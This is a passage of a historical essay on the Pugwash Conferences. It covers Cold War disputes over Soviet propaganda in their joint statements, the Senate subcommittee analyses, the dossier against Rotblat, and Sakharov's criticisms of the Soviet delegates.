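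Feld thought Thompson was being unfair and even suspected paranoia. Bentley Glass assured him that the Russians had not twisted American opinion and that the State and Defense Departments were overestimating how many Americans supported the force. Frank Long, a Cornell scientist, admitted that the statement was "rather hard on the American position" but didn't think this mattered much.

On 31 December Feld answered Thompson that the Soviets might occasionally "achieve some small propaganda advantage", but that this was worth accepting in order to talk with some of the best minds in Eastern Europe. This was a reasonable judgement about the Cold War, since a press release issued in Czechoslovakia probably changed few people's minds about NATO. But Feld considered only what the Soviet Union gained. The greater harm was to Pugwash itself, which was supposed to bring ideas to governments, including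 the one Thompson worked for.

Weinberg saw this more clearly and warned Feld on 5 January 1965 not to dismiss the complaint too quickly. He recalled a conference at which the Russians had "relentlessly and skillfully presented their viewpoint and insisted on their wording". He thought Pugwash was most useful for trying out ideas that the State Department was discussing but had not yet adopted. If the department lost interest, Pugwash could no longer serve that purpose.

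The statement was not the only cause of the chill in Washington, since President Johnson had already declined to send greetings to the Karlovy Vary conference. Not everyone in the United States shared Thompson's view, either. In October 1964 a *New York Times* editorial praised Pugwash's recommendations and claimed that policymakers in Washington and Moscow took them seriously. But Feld was trying to reach those policymakers, and Thompson's letter was a better guide to their mood than the editorial.

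### Venice and Ronneby

The next conference met in Venice in April 1965. Rotblat expected the Russians to ask for a public statement on the war in Vietnam, where American involvement was growing. He told Feld beforehand that he did not object to one but wondered "whether it will not do too much damage to Pugwash" in the United States.

According to the Pugwash Newsletter (1965), the organizers at Venice invited the press and outside guests to the opening session, where two members of the Italian government spoke. The participants also watched a film about Pugwash, with scenes from Karlovy Vary. The Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences, which was under Communist Party control, had commissioned the film, and the Continuing Committee accepted it despite having worried so much about Eaton's publicity.

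Feld believed that many people in Washington saw Venice as a test, and he told Rabinowitch afterwards that he had taken much more of an "establishment" attitude than usual. He wanted the Soviets to consider the trouble Americans faced when they went home. He added that the statements caused problems for the Soviet scientists too, though he doesn't seem to have told the State Department so.

His efforts did not satisfy Thompson, who complained on 23 April that the Venice statements were too critical of the United States and not at all critical of the Soviet Union. He wrote that the American government would probably not view future Pugwash meetings sympathetically unless Pugwash dropped such statements or made them more balanced.

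The same thing happened after the conference at Ronneby, Sweden, in September 1967. Foy Kohler, a deputy under secretary of state, told Rabinowitch that the Continuing Committee's statement was one-sided. He understood that the American participants regarded such statements as a piece of "bacon" for the Soviets to take home. But he thought the statements lowered the standing of the conferences, and he advised Rabinowitch to give up "this ancillary propaganda exercise."

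### Whose views the statements expressed

The Western members seem to have believed the Soviet argument against the multilateral force, not just repeated it. People with no reason to please the Soviet government also opposed the force. Two months before Karlovy Vary, the British science journalist John Maddox wrote in the Pugwash Newsletter (1964) that it would seriously impede the official disarmament talks in Geneva, because the plan to include West Germany was holding up discussion of how to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A delegate to the Geneva talks made much the same objection that summer, according to the records of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (ENDC). Glass and Long defended the Karlovy Vary statement in private letters to Feld, where they could have admitted that the Russians had outmanoeuvred them.

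Western scientists at Pugwash also harshly criticised American policy in Vietnam, as Rubinson notes, so the Soviets hardly needed to persuade them. That defence is weaker for the Ronneby statement, because the Americans, if Kohler understood them correctly, accepted it at least partly as a favour to their Soviet colleagues. Weinberg's recollection also suggests that Soviet delegates sometimes got their way on the wording by refusing to give in.

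Still, Thompson was right that the statements were unbalanced. They could be unbalanced even if every Western signatory believed every word, because an American could criticize Washington in public, while a Soviet delegate who signed a criticism of Moscow was putting his career at risk. Suppose that the participants draft five criticisms of Western policy and five of Soviet policy, and publish only those that both sides accept. (The numbers are invented.)

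| | Criticisms of Western policy | Criticisms of Soviet policy |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | 5 | 5 |
| Acceptable to the Western members | 3 | 4 |
| Acceptable to the Soviet members | 5 | 0 |
| Published | 3 | 0 |

The Western members in this example are more critical of the Soviet Union than of their own side, but they sign a text with three criticisms of the West and none of the Soviet Union. A newspaper reader would conclude that they were more critical of the West. More forceful American negotiators could not have solved the problem, because they could have restored the balance only by blocking criticisms they agreed with, which would have left nothing to publish.

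The Soviet delegates to Kitzbühel signed the passages on secrecy and dogma, which could easily have applied to their own country. They could sign them because the passages named no government. General principles are therefore easier to balance than verdicts on current policy, although a hurried reader may find them bland. The Vienna Declaration was a statement of principles, while the Karlovy Vary release reported opposition to a specific American plan.

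### What the alternatives cost

Kohler's advice to drop the statements was the simplest solution, but when Pugwash issued none after Lac Beauport, Eaton was free to issue his own. Silence can also make a meeting look sinister. The *New York Times* ran a front-page story on the first conference on 11 July 1957, hours before the statement was released, under the headline "Scientists Wary on Giving Data on Nuclear Perils to the World". The Soviet press could have run its campaign that August without a joint statement, since the presence of Soviet scientists at the conference gave it enough to write about.

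Publishing nothing might also have made it harder for the Soviets to attend, because a published statement was a convenient way to show the party that the conferences were useful. This supports Feld's view that the conferences were worth the propaganda. But nobody seems to have tested how much Moscow needed to see published, and a short announcement of the subjects discussed might have been enough.

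If the participants could not agree on a text, the committee could issue one alone. The Pugwash Newsletter (1963) attributes the Dubrovnik press statement to the committee, and in 1966 the committee drew up its statement from the reports of four working groups with members from East and West, according to the Pugwash Newsletter (1966). The participants then did not have to negotiate every sentence, and any of them could truthfully say he had not approved the statement. But this offered very little protection in Washington, and an American participant could still suffer for a text he had never voted on. The committee had also issued the statements from Karlovy Vary and Ronneby, and Thompson blamed the whole Karlovy Vary conference.

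The published statements would have been more honest if they had recorded dissent. One participant abstained from the Vienna Declaration, but anyone who read only its heading would have assumed that everybody had adopted it. In 1957 the participants wrote that their discussions had clarified their differences as well as their agreements, but left the political differences out of the main text. Listing these briefly would have made it harder for the Soviet press to present Pugwash as an ally.

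Published dissent has to be anonymous to preserve the rule against attributing remarks, and even then it over-represents people who are free to dissent. A Soviet scientist who privately agreed with a criticism of his government would have voted against it if his colleagues were watching. The published count would have shown a united Soviet bloc and a divided West, which was roughly how Soviet propaganda presented the two sides. A secret ballot would have helped, though in a small delegation it might not have stayed secret for long.

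Pugwash already routinely sent private reports to governments. The 1963 conference proceedings went to heads of state, interested organizations and former participants. The volume was not for publication, and anyone who wanted to print a paper from it needed permission from the author and the secretary-general. A private report can include proposals that no government is ready to defend in public, and a newspaper cannot easily quote it out of context.

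But a private report can't correct a bad public one. Thompson had received the Karlovy Vary papers along with the statements, but still complained about the statements. Private reports also look suspicious when people learn of them, particularly if only some governments get them. It would be safer to send the same text to every government and announce that it exists.

Governments exploited the privacy of the meetings. In 1965 British officials learned that the State Department discreetly briefed the American participants but sent no official representative, so that it could more easily disown the conferences' conclusions. Two years earlier the Foreign Office had asked whether the Americans planned to plant official views in the discussions at Dubrovnik. If the Soviets knew about the briefings, they had some reason to suspect that the American participants, too, were not speaking only for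 themselves.

The Continuing Committee had also considered managing its own publicity, and in 1962 it discussed founding a Pugwash journal, which might have given its work more favourable attention. Wayland Young, its publicity officer, asked whether an American publisher would be more open to political pressure than a British one. A journal would have let scientists argue under their own names without claiming to speak for the conference. But Topchiev's reluctance to see Szilard's paper printed in the Soviet Union suggests that Soviet readers would have seen little of the journal.

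Eaton disliked this caution. In his 1966 letter he also complained that militant anti-communists had cut back publicity on the "pretense" that great scientists would not talk frankly if newspapers reported what they said. He was wrong to call it a pretense, because both sides needed to try out ideas without consequences. But only who said what needed to stay confidential, so the committee could have published the agenda and the list of participants without making anyone less candid.

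Steven Muller, a political scientist at Cornell, made the most specific proposal for changing the meetings. In a memo to Long on 12 September 1967, four days after the Ronneby conference ended, he warned that Pugwash could become worthless to everyone if people came to see it only as a communist front. He blamed the Russians' habit of using the conferences for propaganda. He wanted the Americans to discuss this "very frankly" with them before the next conference, and to confine polemics to a plenary session so that the working groups, where discussion was most productive, could get on with their prepared papers.

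Muller's plan sensibly accepted that Soviet delegates had speeches to make. They could have denounced American policy in the plenary, reported this to Moscow and then discussed inspection with fewer interruptions. But the plan would not have prevented the dispute over Karlovy Vary, because the criticism of the multilateral force came from a working group. It also depended on keeping the plenary closed. If reporters had been in the room, as they were at the opening session in Venice, the public would have heard only the polemics.

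Rubinson could not establish whether anyone adopted the plan. Kohler's complaint in December of that year is not evidence that the plan failed, because he was objecting to the statement from the Ronneby conference. That conference ended before Muller wrote his memo, according to the dates in the Pugwash Newsletter (1967).

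## Answering suspicion from one's own government

In 1964 the State Department complained that Pugwash statements served Soviet propaganda, repeating a charge that a Senate subcommittee's staff had published three years earlier. Historians working in Soviet archives have since found enough evidence to check much of what the staff alleged.

### The Senate staff analysis

The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee published *The Pugwash Conferences*, a 139-page report, at the end of May 1961. Its chief promoter was Thomas Dodd, a Democratic senator from Connecticut. Paul Rubinson's chapter in Kraft and Sachse calls it the Dodd report and describes Dodd as the subcommittee's chairman, but the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) named James Eastland of Mississippi as chairman when it reprinted the staff's fifteen conclusions later that year.

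The staff wrote that scientists from the free world, though they had sometimes argued strongly, "have not been able to compete with their Communist counterparts". They described the Soviet scientist as a captive of "an inflexible political dogma" who hoped to exploit the conferences to benefit Soviet imperialism.

Rubinson dismisses the staff's sources as friendly articles about Pugwash in left-wing publications such as *The Daily Worker*, but the staff's conclusions seem to rest on a little more than that. The staff considered who had started and paid for the conferences, what posts the Soviet participants held and which newspapers praised the results. From this they inferred the purpose of the meetings and their effect on the Americans.

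This method can work fairly well for the Soviet side. Anyone who knew what office Topchiev held in the party-controlled Academy had good reason to doubt that he attended as a private person. It works badly for the American side, because no one can learn from Topchiev's post or a friendly editorial what an American said to him in a closed meeting. The staff did show some care in noting that one of their charges, that the Soviets had tried to enforce unanimity, might not apply to the Moscow conference of December 1960.

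Senator Dodd was less careful. Eaton (1961) wrote to Russell, Rotblat and others on 18 June that Dodd had appeared on Cleveland television the night before, where he called the Soviet scientists political tools of an international conspiracy and said that the Americans who met them were deceived. In late August Eaton (1961) complained to Russell about a speech Dodd had given in the Senate on 8 August, but the sentence he quoted was quite reasonable. Dodd wanted Western participants to be "armed with the basic facts" about how the communists had tried to shape such conferences. Six years later Steven Muller, who wanted Pugwash to succeed, held a similar view.

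The Senate evidently expected people to read the analysis, since *Printing additional copies of committee print entitled "the Pugwash Conferences"* (Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, 1961) dealt with a further printing. FAS printed the conclusions without rebuttal and told its readers where to buy the full text.

### Fifteen charges and the Soviet files

The table summarizes each conclusion and compares it with historians' findings. "Public record" marks a charge that people could check without an archive.

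| The staff's charge | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The founders included supporters of communist causes, one of them a leading French communist | Confirmed | Joliot-Curie did more to bring about the first conference than the founders later admitted |
| 2. Some founders and sponsors were persistently hostile to the United States | Untested | A judgement about Western opinions, which Soviet files cannot settle |
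| 3. The Soviet government approved the conferences and the party-controlled Academy chose the delegates | Confirmed | The party leadership itself approved the names in 1957 |
| 4. Eaton's money made the conferences possible | Public record; half true | He paid for three of the first six |
| 5. Senior party and military men faced Americans who had far less political experience and attended merely as individuals | Partly confirmed | True of Topchiev's rank; Wiesner was advising Eisenhower |
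| 6. The Soviets tried to impose an international discipline on American scientists that overrode their duty to their government | Untested | The directives historians have described contain no such aim; Topchiev's U-2 letter comes closest |
| 7. The Soviets sought ideological leadership | Confirmed as an aim | The directives of 1958 and 1959 |
| 8. The conferences were part of a Soviet design to discredit American nuclear policy | Partly confirmed | The party ordered a press campaign in 1957, but all Soviet delegations abroad got directives |
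| 9. Moscow flattered Eaton and some American scientists with honours | Public record for Eaton | The Lenin Peace Prize |
| 10. Russell and the Soviets set a tone that weakened the Americans' will to resist | Contradicted for Moscow, otherwise untested | The Soviet delegation reported that the Americans attacked from the start |
| 11. The Soviets and others used the meetings to press for changes in American nuclear policy | Confirmed | The directives told delegates to mobilize scientists for a test ban |
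| 12. The proceedings were secret but went to Khrushchev | Public record; misleading | Pugwash later sent them to other heads of state as well |
| 13. The meetings opened doors to delegations from communist states that Washington did not recognize | Untested | Chinese scientists attended, but this does not show a political purpose |
| 14. The Soviet and American communist press was uniformly favourable | Confirmed for the Soviet press | The Central Committee ordered the coverage in August 1957 |
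| 15. The Americans did not understand how the party controlled Soviet science | Contradicted for the leaders, otherwise untested | Western letters, and Topchiev's own report of complaints at Kitzbühel |

The staff did well on how the Soviet side was organized and what it wanted. They even understated the third charge, since the names had gone higher than the Academy. They did much worse on what happened to the Americans, which their case depended on. The confirmed charges gave readers reason to treat a Soviet speech at Pugwash as a government statement, but not to think that it had persuaded anybody.

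The Soviet press made the staff's work easier by denying true claims. After the Moscow conference, Evgenii Fedorov complained in *Izvestiia* that American newspapers were calling the meeting "some sly maneuver of the Soviet Government." But Topchiev had recommended it to the Central Committee as politically advantageous. The newspapers were wrong to ignore the Western committee members, who had their own reasons for going to Moscow, but Fedorov's account was no more accurate.

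*Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), a 107-page follow-up analysis by the staff of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, covered the movement as it stood that October. It reviewed the conferences and Soviet attempts to influence their work for disarmament. The Soviet files confirm such attempts in the early years, but Lüscher's study ends in 1960, so charges about most of the conferences held between the two analyses are still untested.

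### From Kennedy to Johnson

The first analysis did Pugwash very little harm at the time. The government had been lukewarm even before Dodd spoke. In March 1960 Rabinowitch called on George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, who noted in his diary that he had received "a hard sell of the Pugwash conferences" and told Rabinowitch he was not at all sure of their value. Relations improved under Kennedy, when Wiesner held Kistiakowsky's old job and the president sent the conferences his greetings. The meetings at Stowe went ahead that September, less than four months after the analysis appeared. Senator Jennings Randolph of West Virginia even praised the 1962 conference for saying that full disarmament was "realistic and urgent". Conservative senators took up Dodd's theme again in the test ban hearings of 1963, but the Senate approved the treaty.

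Lyndon Johnson sent greetings to the conference in India in January 1964. On 13 September, Doty and Wiesner cabled from Karlovy Vary to ask Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, for another message. Bundy refused, replying that Pugwash would survive without the "banality" of a "repeated official blessing from on high."

The real reason was a State Department official's handwritten warning to Bundy that a message might hurt the president in an election year "because of congressional criticisms of Pugwashery." Rubinson found no comments on Pugwash in the Congressional Record for 1963 or 1964, and he doubts that Johnson, who won the election in a landslide, had much to fear. But the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee dated its second analysis October 1964, so its staff were probably already working on it when Doty and Wiesner sent their cable. The warning was therefore more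 sensible than the Congressional Record suggests, whether or not the official knew about the analysis.

Johnson took Dodd seriously. As Senate majority leader in 1959, he had welcomed Dodd, enlisted him at once in a fight over the filibuster rule and rewarded him with a prominent role on internal security. He later said that he would be "destroyed" if Dodd ever accused him of being soft on communism. In 1965 a China specialist at the State Department mentioned Dodd in a memo to Bundy, predicting a reaction like McCarthy's if the United States failed to stand firm in South Vietnam. Neither remark concerned Pugwash, but a president this wary of Dodd had little reason to take even a small risk for a greeting.

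Fear of Dodd still doesn't explain everything. If the election had been the main obstacle, a message should have been easier to get afterwards, particularly for a harmless conference. But Johnson sent nothing to the meeting in Addis Ababa at the end of 1965, which was about science in developing countries. In January 1966 Feld wrote to the State Department that the subject had been "of minimum controversial content" and that a message would have been highly appropriate.

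Johnson also thought scientists should work on his domestic programmes and resented their advice on foreign policy, especially as many of them turned against the Vietnam War. The President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of government advisers that no one could plausibly call a Soviet front, lost influence in the same years. This is the best evidence that Pugwash would have lost much of its access under Johnson even if Dodd had ignored it. In 1981 Feld offered another explanation, recalling that Pugwash had "seemed less and less interesting" during détente because the two governments by then had plenty of other ways to talk.

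### What British officials wanted

By 1963 British officials were following Washington's lead on Pugwash. When the Foreign Office asked whether the Americans meant to plant official views at the Dubrovnik conference that September, the British embassy replied that the Americans had a "very relaxed" attitude. It added that the Kennedy administration hoped the scientists would move from disarmament to "non-controversial subjects" such as cooperation on Third World development.

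A Foreign Office minute of February 1965 records that American officials similarly wanted Pugwash to become "more scientific in character and less political". The minute's British author agreed that such a change was overdue.

Rubinson concludes that both governments regarded Pugwash as a communist mouthpiece and hoped to make it a pro-Western one. The question about planting official views supports him. Most of what he quotes, though, suggests that the officials would have been content for Pugwash to stop causing them trouble, which did not require controlling it.

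A Pugwash without disarmament would have been of little use to governments. They could learn something from a Soviet physicist's remarks on inspection, but his views on development aid were hardly worth a discreet briefing. The change of subject also earned no goodwill. The Addis Ababa conference addressed almost exactly the topic the Kennedy administration had recommended two years earlier, yet it was the one for which Feld could not get a greeting. Nothing suggests that the Continuing Committee chose the topic to please Washington, but a committee considering such a concession should first find out what it will get in return.

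### The dossier on Rotblat

Rotblat had faced official suspicion long before Pugwash. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, describes his request to leave Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, towards the end of 1944. James Chadwick, the physicist who led the British scientists there, took the request to the laboratory's intelligence chief, who showed him a thick dossier.

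According to the dossier, Rotblat was a spy who had arranged with a contact in Santa Fe to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland, parachute in and hand over the secrets of the atomic bomb. He admits there was "a grain of truth" in this. He had been meeting someone in Santa Fe, for what he calls a purely altruistic purpose. Chadwick had permitted the visits, but they broke a security regulation.

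Because the agents had recorded dates for the conversations they reported, Rotblat could show that the conversations were fabricated. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but made Rotblat promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving. They agreed on a cover story, that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. A box with all his research notes and correspondence disappeared from the train between Washington and New York, and nobody ever found it.

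Rotblat, writing forty years later, is the source for all of this. That same year he also wrote *The Spy who Never Was*, a piece on the accusation alone.

Others have questioned Rotblat's account of why he left the bomb project. He said he left because Germany had no bomb programme, which removed his reason for working on one. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports a talk by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, who argued that he was pushed out. Rotblat was still a Polish citizen and had refused to become British or American. This worried General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, who did not want people taking its secrets home to other countries after the war. Groves agreed to admit Rotblat only at Chadwick's urging and after a personal interview, which OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history page, also mentions. The interview is unlikely to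 have been thorough, since Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's article, points out that Groves's appointment book has Rotblat arriving at 8:30 a.m. and Groves making a telephone call at 8:45.

In December 1944 some French scientists on the project wanted to go back to Paris and see their former chief, Joliot-Curie, by then a known communist. Groves objected, and the quarrel strained relations between the American and British governments. Brown thinks Chadwick found it simpler to remove everyone who was not British from his team. If Brown is right, Rotblat lost his place partly because of other people's ties to Joliot-Curie, who later helped to start Pugwash.

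The two explanations are compatible, since Rotblat could have wanted to leave a job that his superiors also wanted him to give up. He warned in 1985 that he had left out personal elements that may have been important. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that his papers are inconsistent with parts of his account. The agreed cover story may be one reason for the inconsistencies, because it required him to give colleagues an explanation that he later said was not the real one. None of these doubts about his account supports the charge of spying.

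Rotblat could clear himself because the charges against him were specific. Few of the charges Dodd made were specific. For example, nobody can use a diary to disprove the charge that he was in an atmosphere that weakened his will to resist Soviet aggression.

### How the scientists answered

Rotblat's main evidence that Pugwash had respectable support was his second survey of British scientists, in which supporters outnumbered opponents by 48 percent to 27. He was pleased with the result. The survey may understate support, since most of its recipients had presumably ignored the first one, so the keenest supporters would be missing.

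The reasons they gave are less encouraging. Only 7.5 percent said they disagreed with "the Pugwash ideas", another 2 percent disliked the views of the committee's members, and 1.5 percent disliked the name. These total 11 percent, so at least 16 percent of the respondents opposed Pugwash but gave another excuse for their silence. Some may have been among the 17.5 percent who wanted nothing to do with politics, or the 15 percent who claimed that they never answered questionnaires on principle, which their replies to this one contradicted.

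Rotblat could use these numbers to show that Pugwash was not a fringe cause among British scientists, but he could not use them to answer Dodd. British scientists' opinions of the conferences had no bearing on Soviet delegates' orders, and the most damaging suspicion was in Washington. Rabinowitch had a better opportunity to address it, because almost one in five of the National Academy members who answered his own survey had opposed the meetings out of distrust of Soviet intentions. He could have asked them what would have reassured them, but his analysis dealt almost entirely with what kinds of meetings to hold next.

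The other reassurance Rotblat sought was official greetings. Before the Venice conference in 1965, he urged the Americans to get a message from President Johnson, because people would take its absence "as a withdrawal of support for Pugwash by the establishment of the USA." He was probably right, but Pugwash had created this problem for itself. Its participants represented only themselves, so it had no obvious need for a president's blessing, but after it had received several, people would notice if one was missing. Some Western scientists had also held Khrushchev's telegram to the Kitzbühel conference against their Soviet colleagues, and a Soviet participant could have read Kennedy's messages the same way.

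The best answer on record was one Feld gave privately. In April 1966 Frank Long passed on a story from the president of Cornell University, whose Italian friends had seen a poster for a Pugwash meeting in Italy and told him that every Italian on it was a Communist Party member and that "the Commies seem to have taken over Pugwash here." Feld, who was one of the speakers, went through the names. The physicist Edoardo Amaldi was "absolutely fine in all respects." Carlo Schaerf was no communist, and Arangio Ruiz had long caused the communists trouble. Another man was well to the left of Feld and Long but not, as far as Feld knew, a party member, and the one Pole on the list was "certainly a Communist."

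Rubinson finds this reply rather casual and refreshing, because other antinuclear groups went to great lengths to appease anti-communist politicians. It was also informative, since Feld separated what he knew from what he didn't and admitted the part of the charge that was true. Rubinson found no sign that the Pugwash leaders replied to Dodd's fifteen charges. In 1961 they could have answered as Feld did, conceding that the party controlled the Soviet delegation but disputing that the Americans had failed to notice. They could also have cited the letter that FAS had published the year before, in which the American committee members announced that they had declined even secretarial help from Eaton for the Moscow conference.

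The Americans had reasons not to reply publicly. A reply would have given Dodd more publicity, and conceding that the party controlled the Soviet delegates might have embarrassed those delegates in front of their own government. But when the State Department later made much the same complaints as Dodd, the Americans had no published answer to refer to.

Linus Pauling sued several publications for calling him a communist sympathizer, among them the conservative magazine *National Review*. In 1966 he thanked Feld for a copy of Rotblat's history of Pugwash, which had been useful in that case. His early suits went well, but the later ones failed after the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) made it much harder for public figures to prove libel. Pugwash could not have afforded to sue, and it avoided publicity anyway.

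### Two suspicions and one committee

Rubinson finds that the American group worried far more about looking like a tool of the CIA than of Moscow. When Thompson complained about propaganda, Feld replied that it hardly mattered. But after newspapers exposed the CIA's secret funding of private organizations in 1967, Feld wrote that the problem needed "careful consideration and treatment on our part", and he and his colleagues discussed it for months.

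The evidence is somewhat lopsided because much of it comes from Feld's correspondence, and he joined the Continuing Committee only in 1963, two years after Dodd's attack. The Americans had also been less relaxed about anti-communism in 1960, when they broke publicly with Eaton largely because of it. But the letters do support Rubinson's account of the mid-1960s.

The Americans had sensible reasons for reacting differently to the two charges. They already knew that the Soviet delegates answered to the party, so they learned little from Dodd. Secret CIA money would have involved the Americans themselves, and they might not have known about it. Pugwash would lose influence on American policy if Washington believed Dodd, but it might lose the people who made the conferences worth holding if the Soviets and the European left believed the CIA charge. European members were also gaining influence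 in Pugwash at the time. Feld, writing from Paris, attributed some of his "paranoid" thoughts to "constant exposure to French Americophobia".

Anything the group did about one suspicion tended to make the other worse. Thompson and Scoville had in effect offered to look more kindly on Pugwash if the Americans got the statements changed. Accepting would have pleased the State Department but confirmed the Europeans' fears. It would also have made the Americans less interesting to the Soviets, who could already hear the State Department's positions at the official talks in Geneva.

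Some closeness to the government was still necessary. Wiesner was valuable to both sides because he could take an idea to the president, which a group of Americans unknown in Washington could not have done. Feld tried to distinguish between hearing the government's advice and taking its orders. The distinction is good, but an outsider would have found it very hard to check.

Rubinson credits the group with giving up political influence to keep its independence, which is a little generous. By his own account it never took an official position on the dilemma, and under Johnson it had less and less influence to give up. Its position at the end of 1964 was especially poor, because the president had visibly stopped sending greetings while the State Department went on discreetly briefing American participants. The American group could have reduced the risk of a scandal, and lost nothing, by telling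 its Soviet colleagues about the briefings, which most of them probably assumed were happening already.

In March 1967 Feld assured Rotblat that, after their "narrow escape from CIA infiltration", the Americans would take care to keep their list of participants "clean". He cannot have meant free of government advisers, because that would have excluded Wiesner and Doty.

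## Responding to persecution and war

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, complained that Pugwash's Soviet participants would not criticize their own government, whereas the American officials who distrusted Pugwash objected to its criticism of the United States. Sakharov wrote to the conferences in 1975 and 1982. Between those letters, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and banished him from Moscow without trial. Pugwash had to decide whether to protest, knowing its Soviet members could not join in, or keep discussing missiles with them.

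### Sakharov's letters

Sakharov's essay on peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom appeared abroad in July 1968, and the government barred him from secret work. From 1970 he worked mainly to defend victims of political repression, and he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975.

According to *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, his main worry in 1982 was that Soviet delegates behaved as "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". He thought this made Pugwash less useful for discussing world security. He wanted Pugwash to apply equal standards to both superpowers, defend human rights and protect persecuted scientists.

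He meant the 1982 letter for a meeting in Canada on Pugwash's twenty-fifth anniversary, but it reached the West only months later, so the participants could not respond to it. It is unclear how, if at all, the leadership replied to either letter.

Sakharov's description of the delegates was harsh but largely fair. In *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, Rotblat told the peace researcher Metta Spencer about a 1973 meeting where Vasily Emelyanov, a senior Soviet atomic energy official, convened a working group. Another Soviet participant, whom Rotblat took for a KGB man, disliked the group's text and rebuked Emelyanov in front of everyone, and Emelyanov could not fight back. Rotblat praised three Soviet scientists for speaking their minds, but two of them, Tamm and Artsimovich, had died before Sakharov wrote his first letter.

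On 22 January 1980 the authorities seized Sakharov in the street and flew him to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. They forbade him to meet, telephone or write to foreigners, even about physics. In *Andrei Sakharov From Exile* (1983), he complained that some of his Soviet colleagues were telling people abroad that he opposed détente and arms control, and that the state had treated him mildly. In fact he supported SALT II, the 1979 treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, and he thought that preventing nuclear war took priority over every other international problem.

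Sakharov did not say that his colleagues had made these claims at Pugwash. But if Soviet scientists were spreading them at international meetings, a Western host who avoided the subject to spare his guests' feelings left a false account unanswered. Sakharov could not correct it himself. He wrote that he and his wife, Elena Bonner, had no protection except public attention.

### The argument for carrying on

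Pugwash held a workshop on nuclear forces in Europe two days before Sakharov's arrest. In the Pugwash Newsletter for January 1980, Martin Kaplan, the director-general, wrote that Pugwash had a unique function in keeping channels open when official exchanges broke down. He called NATO's plan to station new missiles in Western Europe an "extremely dangerous development". He referred to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan only as "the intervening events in Afghanistan", and he warned against the "hot emotionalism" of the public and some politicians.

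Kaplan may have finished the editorial before he heard about Sakharov. A second workshop met in April, and its joint report in the Pugwash Newsletter mentioned "events in South-West Asia" without naming the Soviet Union as the invader. Participants could address the invasion more openly at the workshop itself. E. E. Galal, an Egyptian, submitted a paper that set the Soviet account of Afghanistan beside the Western one, in which Soviet troops had imposed a government on the Afghans.

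Rotblat and the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero gave the best argument for this restraint in a paper for the April workshop. They wrote that arms control had to continue even in a bad political climate, because a side that gave it up over "extraneous international developments" would be implying that only the other side benefited. If a limit on missiles makes both countries safer, abandoning it to punish one of them harms both. The argument is sound, but it only shows that governments should keep negotiating. A group of scientists could have kept discussing missiles while also protesting about Afghanistan.

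Sakharov would have disputed the word "extraneous". He thought a government that jailed people for speaking and kept its society closed could not be trusted to honour its agreements. This is too strong as a general rule. The Soviet Union was just as closed when it signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which Sakharov had helped to promote, and that treaty did not rest on trust. His argument was stronger for agreements that depended on inspectors or on honest Soviet data.

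It is unclear whether Rotblat privately tried to help Sakharov. In the same April issue, he praised Pugwash's president, the chemist Dorothy Hodgkin, as one of the few scientists with the courage to "speak out against iniquities and social injustice". The joint reports of 1980 fell short of that standard.

### Equal standards

The Pugwash Council, by then the governing body, could be blunt when it wanted to. After the 1981 conference at Banff, Canada, it published a statement in the Pugwash Newsletter that deplored Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The statement also called for full implementation of the United Nations human rights covenants and the relevant parts of the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 agreement in which the Soviet bloc accepted human rights commitments. The human rights passage named no country and ended by giving priority to "the right to survive".

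At Banff the Council also publicly protested the Canadian government's refusal to grant visas to two invited participants on security grounds. A later Pugwash Newsletter confirmed that both were Soviet. One of them had attended the first conference in 1957. Kaplan wrote that with more notice the Council would very likely have cancelled the whole conference.

Only four Soviet participants had been there, and Topchiev was dead. Of the other three, Pavlichenko is the most likely. He had attended both Geneva workshops the year before and was the one most likely to worry a security service. Rotblat told Spencer that he had known Pavlichenko was a KGB man. At the first conference, Rabinowitch had caught Pavlichenko changing what he was supposed to translate. If this identification is right, the Council nearly cancelled a conference on behalf of a man Rotblat considered a KGB minder.

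The Council had a defensible reason to protest, because a host government that can veto participants effectively controls the invitation list. Its Soviet members could hardly have signed a criticism of Moscow, but the Council could have kept to general principles, as the signatories of the Vienna Declaration had. Instead it named Israel and Canada, and so did not meet Sakharov's demand for equal standards.

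Sakharov and Bonner began a hunger strike on 22 November 1981 because the authorities would not let their daughter-in-law, Liza Alexeyeva, join her husband in America. Sakharov wrote to French mathematicians and physicists that she had become a hostage to his public activities. The Pugwash Newsletter reported that participants discussed the fast that winter in closed sessions or private conversations, along with Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights and martial law in Poland. These talks probably came too late to help, because the Soviet authorities had given in over Alexeyeva a few days before the Polish government imposed martial law on 13 December.

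Pugwash had already arranged to hold its 1982 conference in Warsaw and went ahead that August. Martial law was in force until the end of the year, according to Hansard (1983), the record of the British Parliament. In a letter, Pugwash's Geneva office called the conference "bruising but necessary" and complained about a "malicious" article by Flora Lewis in the *New York Times*.

The Polish government benefited from the conference. On 8 September its representative at the official disarmament talks asked for the conference's declaration, "The Dangers of Nuclear War", to be circulated as an official document (Committee on Disarmament, *Letter dated 8 September 1982 from the Permanent Representative*, 1982). Ninety-seven Nobel laureates also supported the declaration. A government that was holding its own country under military rule could thus present itself to other diplomats as the host of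 a peace movement. It did not need to misquote anyone, because an even-handed declaration suited it well. The episode is the best evidence in the Pugwash record for the view that dialogue lends respectability to a persecutor.

### Czechoslovakia in 1968

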